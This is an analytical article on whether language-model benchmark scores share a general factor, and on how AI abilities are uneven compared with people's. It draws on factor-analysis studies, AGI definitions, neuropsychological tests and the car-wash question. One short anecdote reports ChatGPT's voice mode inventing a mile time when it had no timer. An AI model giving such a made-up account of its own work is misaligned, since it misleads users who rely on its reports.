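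Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and narrowed these to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. Their 12 tests included school mathematics problems, questions about law and medicine, and a test in which the model must identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. In people, the mean is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

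Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests into four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain-specific knowledge, and reading and writing. A statistical model with these four abilities below a general factor failed because it gave negative variances, which are impossible. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

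For 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, the variance formula for human test scores implies that the first principal component explains (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75 per cent, of the variance. The reported figure is lower because a factor, unlike a component, excludes variance specific to a single test, and because the second factor accounts for some of the shared variance.

The human categories fit the individual correlations badly. The everyday-scene test, classed as fluid reasoning, correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests in that category, but at 0.95 with a reading test. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, one classed as fluid reasoning and the other as quantitative knowledge. Both sets were short, which adds random error to the scores, but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.44.

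The models' correlations are higher than people's partly because the models' tests contain less random error. Half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions, and a model doesn't get tired. But the mean correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since none measured spatial ability. In people, though, even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so similarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference either.

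### Model size

One possible common cause is a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (its weights and similar adjustable numbers). Size correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes counting objects, recognising sarcasm and tracking items as people swap them. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. To try to remove the effect of model size, he fitted a curve that predicted each task's scores from size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, about the same as in human samples.

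A simple calculation shows that a fall of this size is plausible. If size accounts for a share s of the variance in every task, removing it changes a correlation r to

(r − s) / (1 − s)

If a third variable correlates positively with two test scores and accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in each, controlling for it reduces a correlation of 0.64 between the scores to 0.48. Kearns's curves accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task.

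He also found that one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared, and concluded that this factor was largely a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes model size, the largest factor accounts for only 41 per cent. But the share was already 41 per cent in an analysis that left model size out and only put the scores on a different scale, so the drop isn't evidence about model size. The new scale stretches differences near the top and bottom, so that a rise from 88 to 95 per cent counts for about as much as one from 50 to 73. When Zhu rescaled another set of scores in a similar way, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. The general factor's share therefore depends partly on the scale researchers choose for the scores.

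Even if the factor mostly reflects size, it could still be general. If extra parameters improve performance on nearly everything, size is a common cause of the kind Spearman was looking for. Researchers can vary the size of a model experimentally, which they can't do with a person's brain. Ilić and Gignac mention one such experiment, in which Anil and colleagues built versions of Google's PaLM 2 model with 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not at an even rate on every test.

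### One capability, and "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score meant to describe each model's overall capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this score is a very good guide to a model's results on particular benchmarks. It would be a poor guide if different abilities varied independently.

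In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive, from 0.19 to 0.30, on tests as different as graduate-level science and computer-aided design.

The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and very advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst saw it and said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI, so the component may distinguish the two companies as much as it describes Claude.

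Epoch AI filled in missing scores, because few models have scores on every test. It estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models, which assumes that models alike on some tests are alike on others. The estimates may therefore have made the data look more orderly than they are.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor in language models was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since weakened. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. He then divided the models by release date and analysed four tests, covering academic knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

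| Models released | Number of models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began building models for step-by-step reasoning, programming and the use of tools. He considers the statistical conclusions provisional because the samples are so small.

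The 64 per cent is especially weak evidence. To see what chance alone could produce, Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation. With the seven models of the middle period, the first component still reached 64 per cent in about one shuffle in 20. Chance has even more influence with four models, so the last group can't show whether the general factor was strong, weak or absent.

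The fall from 92 to 80 per cent could also have happened without any specialisation, if the later models were closer together in overall ability. Suppose every score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 4 and a test-specific part with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component of four tests accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. If the next group of models has half the standard deviation in general ability, the variance of that ability falls from 4 to 1. The correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5 per cent, even though the tests depend on general ability as before. A similar drop is likely when tests become too easy, because the best models all score near the maximum.

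Krakauer offers a second argument for specialisation. He removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this to mean that being stronger in one area makes a model weaker in another. But the calculation itself produces most of the negative average. All five tests had nearly equal weights, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, that alone gives a mean correlation of about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming.

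Zhu uses newer and better data, from a leaderboard for which Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, in the same way. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 tests that Zhu used. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance.

The mean correlation between the tests was 0.79, so the variance formula gives the component a share of (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81 per cent. This differs slightly from the actual share because the formula assumes equal correlations and because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, which compare the order of the models rather than their exact scores. As with human tests, the component's share adds little information beyond the correlations.

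So the general factor had not disappeared by the middle of 2026. But Zhu's sample includes models of very different strength, which raises the correlations, whereas Krakauer's last group contains only four leading models. When Krakauer analysed the four tests for all his models together, the first component also explained more than 90 per cent of the variance throughout. The two results are compatible, since one dimension accounts for most of the differences across a wide range of models, while the differences among a few of the best may follow another pattern.

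### One factor retained, several useful

A set of 12 tests always has 12 components, and the smallest are mostly noise, so statisticians need a rule for deciding how many to keep. The rules compare eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, measured in units of one standardised test's variance. If the 12 tests were uncorrelated, all 12 eigenvalues would be 1. Zhu's first two are 9.53 and 0.91, so the second component carries 0.91/12, or about 8 per cent, of the variance.

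The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This can keep too many, because in a small sample even unrelated tests correlate a little by chance. Parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only components larger than nearly all of their random counterparts. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis required the first component to exceed 1.79 and the second 1.57. Both rules keep only one component. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances the improvement in fit from extra factors against the added complexity, favours four factors.

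The number of dimensions found can depend on the rule used to count them and on how many models were tested. In an analysis of nine models on six tests, Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. The Kaiser rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis rejects it because random scores for so few models can give values up to about 1.92. With thousands of models, chance correlations are close to zero, so parallel analysis keeps dimensions that are much smaller.

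| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others (2023) | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

The number of factors found also depends on the tests. Burnell and his colleagues found three factors among only 29 models, but their tasks were varied. According to Zhu, Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and a variance threshold to extract eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The NeuroCognition study found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models. All of these counts are consistent with a strong general factor, since smaller factors can exist alongside it.

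A single factor can be worth keeping even if it doesn't fully explain the correlations among test scores. Parallel analysis indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a model with only that factor fitted badly.

Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting each model's score on it from its scores on the other eleven, using either their average alone or three factors that summarised them. On the four benchmarks that imitate paid or practical work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks, the average accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors for 81 per cent.

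The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and a similar gain appeared on seven of the other eight benchmarks. However, the average did better than the three factors with two prediction methods based on decision trees. Those methods were less accurate overall, so their results are weaker evidence, but they show that the advantage of the three factors depends on the prediction method.

Keeping one factor is consistent with predicting better with three, because parallel analysis checks whether a second dimension is larger than chance would produce in a sample of this size, whereas the prediction test checks whether it contains any useful information. If two models have the same average but one is much better at working in a computer terminal, that difference can help predict their scores on other practical tasks. For most comparisons, though, Zhu's results suggest that a single average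 contains most of the useful information.

### Why the scores rise together

In a group of children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI test scores can correlate for a similar reason, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, the trend over time accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance on individual tests. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations among five tests remained positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

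Zhu made a similar adjustment to the 12 tests, and the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. That estimate is very uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Both studies suggest that date inflates the general factor, but neither suggests that date produces all of it.

Removing the effect of release date may also hide real gains in general ability. A model released in 2026 may have more parameters, more training data and better training methods than one from 2024, and some of these could improve general ability. Similarly, adjusting for age would hide most of the growth in children's reasoning, although that growth is real.

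Training data is another possible cause. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on more of this text learns more about law, medicine and history at the same time. This could explain why Ilić and Gignac's three knowledge tests, on quite different subjects, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, even if knowing one subject doesn't help a model with the others.

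Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and can train for all of them. If some developers did this more than others, scores on unrelated benchmarks would correlate across models, even if training for one benchmark did not improve scores on another.

Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals. Counting them as independent makes the sample look more informative than it is. Zhu checked for this by keeping one configuration of each model, which left 89. The largest factor's share of the common variance then rose to 90.2 per cent, so near-copies did not explain the factor's strength in that sample.

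The correlations also depend on which machines researchers include. All these studies compare language models, which developers build for a wide range of uses. Suppose 90 language models take an arithmetic test and a reading test, and their scores correlate at 0.8. Now add ten pocket calculators that score three standard deviations above the models' average on arithmetic and three below it on reading. Across all 100 machines, the correlation is about −0.05. Adding a few narrow systems is enough to remove the positive manifold, even though the language models are unchanged.

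### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI sorts the possible causes of these correlations into two groups. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers work to improve each ability.

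The deep explanation resembles Spearman's common cause. In the contingent explanation, abilities are connected by the developers' plans and budgets rather than by something in the model. People have no close equivalent, although a school that teaches every subject has a similar influence.

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent explanation. But when developers began training large networks to predict ordinary text, the same networks improved on many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems, which seems to fit the deep explanation better.

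Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and its models became excellent at these but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the second component is small, may be partly noise, and could exist alongside a strong general ability. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which suggests that improvement in one area doesn't automatically extend to others. This evidence is also indirect, because such training might still have broad benefits.

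Giving models an unusual test that developers had not trained for could distinguish the explanations. Scores that closely followed general capability would support the deep explanation, and scores that did not would support the contingent one. Epoch AI identifies two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a test is unusual for a model. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention than tests on which they do well, so the well-known examples are a biased sample.

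A more direct experiment would be to give one of two identical copies of a model extra practice at programming, then test both on law, mathematics and everyday reasoning. In a deep world, the trained copy should improve in all these areas as well as in programming, while in a contingent world it should improve only in programming. The PaLM 2 experiment doesn't settle the matter, because extra parameters could help a model learn many separate abilities at once. The answer may well be in between, with programming practice helping a lot with logic but hardly at all with history.

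The difference matters for predicting progress. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, developers can still make models better at nearly everything, but each improvement takes separate work. A model that scores high on 30 benchmarks might do poorly on another if its developers hadn't prepared it for that kind of task.

### Reasoning or acquired knowledge

A general factor could reflect a capacity to reason or how much a model has learned. Gignac and a colleague had earlier argued that language models may show "artificial achievement" instead of intelligence, because intelligence involves solving new problems. Ilić and Gignac therefore chose the neutral name "artificial general ability" for their factor and left the question open. Krakauer says they concluded in favour of achievement, which is a stronger claim than their abstract makes.

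It is unclear from the tests whether the general factor reflects knowledge or reasoning. In Ilić and Gignac's study, a combination of statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the factor, 0.96, and such questions need both. On five tests, Krakauer found almost equal weights for academic knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. When he used six tests, programming had a much lower weight than the others, and he concluded that the factor mainly reflects reasoning with knowledge. However, only nine models had taken all six tests.

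Zhu's three-factor analysis separates the two somewhat better. After adjusting for release date, Zhu found one factor associated mainly with academic knowledge, another with difficult physics and hard reasoning, and a third with practical work. The knowledge and hard-reasoning factors correlated at 0.72. If these factors are real, models that know more also tend to be better at hard problems, but knowledge and hard reasoning are not the same. Zhu presents the analysis as exploratory because parallel analysis supports only one factor.

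The same question can measure different things in people and machines. A mathematics problem tests a pupil's reasoning if the pupil has never seen one like it, but a language model's training data may include the problem, its solution and hundreds of close variants. Kearns notes that models can get unrealistically high scores by memorising benchmark questions, and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift their performance drastically. A different name would hardly affect someone who had worked out the answer.

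A test can measure fluid reasoning only if its problems are new to the test-taker, and most of these benchmarks don't guarantee that. A high correlation between a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test might therefore mean that good reasoners acquire more knowledge, as Cattell believed of people, or that both tests measure what the models learned from their training data.

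## Uneven abilities in test batteries, everyday questions and work

Correlations among test scores show whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, but not how any model compares with a person. Suppose three language models score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a knowledge test and 2, 4 and 6 per cent on a memory test, while a typical adult scores 60 and 95 per cent. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, because the formula for a correlation subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, so the level of the scores has no effect. The general factor would be as strong as possible, yet all three models would score above the adult on knowledge and far below on memory.

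To find such gaps, researchers have to measure each ability separately and compare it with human performance. They usually find that AI systems have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues drew up a profile of this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities from CHC theory and gave each 10 points, so an AI that matched a well-educated adult on all ten would score 100. Many of the tasks that test these abilities are easy for people.

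| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
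| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A pocket calculator would earn about one point, for doing sums quickly, and none for mathematics as a whole, because even the arithmetic tasks include word problems.

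The subscores are uneven too. GPT-5 scored 6 for hearing, from full marks for transcribing speech and two of the three points for its own voice. It got no points for keeping a beat, comparing notes or telling similar speech sounds apart. In reasoning, it lost half the points for finding rules and the only point available for adapting to feedback.

The zero for memory storage is probably the most important number in the table. GPT-5 could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Developers work around this by giving a model very long texts to read, such as all the code of a program, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

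Burnell and colleagues, whose framework has ten faculties, would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept that this is odd, rather like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The choice matters a great deal for memory. A model with a notebook in its harness might perfectly recall an address it was given yesterday, so it could score much higher as part of a system than on its own.

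The scores also depend on the grader, and two graders may disagree. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table describes a model from 2025, not the best systems of late 2026.

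### Whether strengths should offset gaps

GPT-5's total of 57 comes from adding up the ten scores, which lets ten points for mathematics make up for none in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this. He argues that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness limits the whole system, just as an engine is limited by its worst part. He proposes a family of averages in which a number p controls how far strengths can offset gaps:

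M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, as fractions of full marks. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, one takes the square roots of the scores, averages them and squares the result. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores and is therefore zero if any score is zero.

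GPT-5's fractions are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their square roots add up to about 7.0, so the average root is 0.70 and its square is 0.49. Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5 improved only at storing memories, from 0 to 30 per cent:

| Average | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 54% |

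The same improvement adds 3 points on one scale and 54 on another. Both numbers are valid, because the two averages rest on different assumptions about what memory is for.

Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are 58, 50 and 16 per cent. They differ partly because he used an earlier total, but the 16 per cent also depends on his replacing a score of zero with one millionth to keep the geometric mean from falling to zero. That number is arbitrary, and using one billionth instead would have halved the result to about 8 per cent. The substitute would be 1,000 times smaller, which divides the mean by the tenth root of 1,000, or almost exactly 2. The same problem affects his preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24 per cent.

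He points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle tests, and that these results are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the match.

The argument about bottlenecks is better. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90 but no memory storage would be seriously impaired. But the geometric mean also gives absurd results for people. A deaf accountant would get zero for hearing and therefore zero overall, although nobody would say that deafness removes general intelligence. With an ordinary average, the accountant would lose the ten points for hearing and at most a few more.

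The appropriate average depends on how a task combines the abilities. If a job consists of ten separate tasks that each need one ability, the ordinary average measures how much of the job a system can do. If every task needs all ten abilities, the weakest one matters most. Preparing a company's accounts over several months, for example, might need most of the ten. Real jobs contain both kinds of task, so no single value of p is right for all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile along with the total, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

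Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total. Earlier tests, they say, lack such robust comparisons with people. They illustrate the idea with three hypothetical systems.

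In this scheme, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. If the ten faculties correlated with one another at 0.4, as mental tests typically do, only about 6 people in 100 would meet that standard. People's abilities are uneven too, but a person rarely scores zero on one faculty and perfectly on another.

### Testing machines for human abilities

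Psychologists settled the list of human abilities in CHC theory long before anyone wanted to test a language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this in the approach's favour, since a developer can't pass by choosing the ten areas in which its system is strong. One limit it notes is that the approach requires breadth across the ten areas but not the ability to cope with new conditions.

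But the list may not suit machines. CHC theory came from correlations among people's scores, and Ilić and Gignac found that the correlations among language models' scores don't follow the same categories very well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the theory can be useful for organising tests even if machines don't have the same structure of abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have some that people lack.

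A test can also measure a different ability when a machine takes it. Repeating a string of digits is hard for a person because the digits fade from memory. A language model has the digits in its input the whole time, so the task is closer to copying.

Theories built on differences among people also miss abilities that everyone has. If scores on a task don't vary, they can't correlate with anything, so the ability never appears as a factor. Hendrycks and colleagues had to add common-sense questions to the battery, under general knowledge. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on them, but much newer models have had trouble with more unusual everyday questions.

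### Three tests from the clinic

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) looked at fewer abilities more closely in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions, often in patients. They gave text and image versions of it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

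One test is Raven's matrices, with strings of characters in place of shapes in the text version.

Another tests spatial working memory. A token is in one of eight boxes, and the player opens boxes until it turns up. It then moves to a box that has not yet held it, and so on until every box has had its turn. A good player doesn't reopen a box that is already known to be empty. The score is

(tokens found / tokens in total) × (1 − pointless guesses / valid guesses)

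A player who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of them pointless, scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.9. A harder version has twelve boxes and two kinds of token.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by shape, colour or number without being told which rule applies. The only feedback is whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and find the new rule.

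The best models equalled or beat the human volunteers on text in all three tests. They did worse on images, often much worse. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version of the box test, but 0.99 when the same information was also given in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, and its scores varied widely across three identical runs (standard deviation 0.38).

People and models also found different parts of the box test hard. Eleven volunteers scored 0.90 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so forgetting caused most of their mistakes. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard image version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, whereas models struggle to use information they already have. But the experiment did not test how well the models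 would have remembered the moves without the record.

Only nine people tried the text version of the matrices, and they got 43 to 44 per cent right. The human figure of 81 per cent for the image version comes from an earlier study of different people. The finding that pictures suit people better and text suits models better is therefore less secure for the matrices than for the boxes, where the same volunteers did about equally well on both versions.

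Hints about which patterns to look for did not significantly change the models' accuracy on the matrices. More surprisingly, four models did better on the multiple-choice text version when Haznitrama and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning. They attribute this to long chains of thought giving a model more chances to be misled by the wrong options.

The card test shows how much a test's details can matter. *A Definition of AGI* uses the card test as its example of adapting to feedback, the skill on which GPT-5 scored zero. In NeuroCognition, the models as a group did better on the card test than on the other two tests, and more of them reached the human range. The two results come from different versions of the test and different scoring methods, so neither shows whether models can adapt in general.

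The ten models' overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. The same models thus have both a strong general factor and a jagged profile. However, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which versions of the tasks were easy or hard for them. For the other eight, the resemblance was close to zero or negative, so a model with an average score in the human range may make very different mistakes from people.

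### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026 a simple question spread online: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to R&D World, the company Opper put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them said to walk.

Opper asked each model once in that test. A model that gives the right answer half the time could have been counted in either group, so the count is better evidence about models in general than about any one of them.

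Yubo Li and colleagues later studied the cause and found that, in six open-source models, the short distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. The models seem to have followed a rule of thumb that is nearly always right, since people do walk 50 metres to a shop or a café. Nikankin and colleagues found that models also use rules of thumb for arithmetic. IBM Think gave a more charitable explanation, that the intent behind the question is partly ambiguous. Most people would assume that the person wants to wash the car, though someone might conceivably be walking over to ask about prices.

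Other everyday failures have different causes. R&D World reports that, in Stanford's AI Index for 2026, the best model on a test called ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. Yet a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level. Working out the time from the angles of two hands takes only trivial mathematics, so models presumably struggle to see where the hands are. That fits the low vision scores in both test batteries.

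In another case, a man asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, told it to stop after a few seconds and was told he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. A person without a watch couldn't have timed the run either, but would have said so. The missing timer was a gap in the harness, but the model also failed to recognise that gap and invented a time.

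These examples don't show whether the best models of late 2026 still make such mistakes. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts. His impression is informed, but it is not a systematic test. Famous questions are poor evidence because developers can train their models on the answers, so a new question of the same type would be a better test than the car wash question.

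### Why easy things can be hard for machines

The pattern is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

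Moravec's account fits the clock example quite well, but not the car wash example, which involves no seeing or moving. The account also doesn't explain why language models improved faster at programming than at writing, since both are recent skills by evolutionary standards.

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's explanation for this unevenness. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. No automatic check can decide whether an essay is good or a consultant's advice is wise, so progress in those areas is slower and harder to measure.

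Karpathy also thinks that people disagree about AI partly because they use different products. Some have tried only a free version or the voice mode and remember its silly mistakes. Others pay for the newest models and use them for professional programming, where a system may work for an hour and reorganise a large body of code. If he is right, some of the jaggedness people describe in public comes from comparing one model's strengths with another's weaknesses. The clock and olympiad results may also come from different models, so comparing them requires caution.

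Ease of checking is only part of the explanation, because developers must also think a skill worth training. Models were bad at reading clocks, although a computer can easily check their answers and draw millions of clocks for practice. Programming has many paying customers and clock reading has very few. This account is close to Epoch AI's contingent explanation of the general factor.

### A model that solves only hard puzzles

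Bhatia (2026) shows in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* how imitation alone can produce uneven abilities. He trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid.

Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved them all with a conventional program, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in those solutions, using no other text.

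He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made on 2,996 of them, solved two with different moves, and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training data included only a million.

Next he gave it a board one move away from the solution. The model made several moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed to stop when the puzzle was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

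The model failed on these two boards because it had almost certainly never seen a training sentence that began with a board that easy. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards contain, on average, a third of one such board. Boards as easy as these two are far rarer still.

Yet the model had seen nearly finished puzzles a million times, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. It finished correctly when it reached such a position by its own play, and failed only when the same position came at the start of the sentence. So it had learned how solutions to scrambled boards continue, without learning, as a person would, that the goal is to put the tiles in order.

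People learn the puzzle in the opposite direction, from easy boards to hard ones, so a person who can solve hard boards can probably solve easy ones too. That inference did not hold for this model, much as Chollet argued about chess programs.

Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained on only one puzzle, so its failure doesn't prove that large models fail at everyday questions for the same reason. Developers train large models on a vast range of text and then on many kinds of task. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure. But KataGo's developer tried a similar fix, and new attackers still beat the program. When a system imitates without understanding the goal, it's hard to predict where it will fail next.

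### A trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests of separate abilities are no substitute for watching a system do a whole piece of work. Mollick tried this with Fable 5.2 in late 2026 and concluded that it "almost" met a limited definition of AGI, "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a computer can be used for. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of the tasks.

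One task was to turn a small keyboard with a few coloured lights into a games console. As far as Mollick could tell, no public instructions for this existed. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick also asked Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before launching the business, so nobody knows whether Fable could have found customers or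 kept it running. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

For a third task, Fable recreated a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game. Fable corrected each fault within minutes when told about it, but detected none of them on its own. Mollick wasn't sure whether this was a weakness in the model or his own failure to say what he wanted.

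The research task best illustrates the difference between parts and wholes. Fable chose a question about company registration, found the data and wrote the analysis. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research design was clever and, on a first reading, that the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

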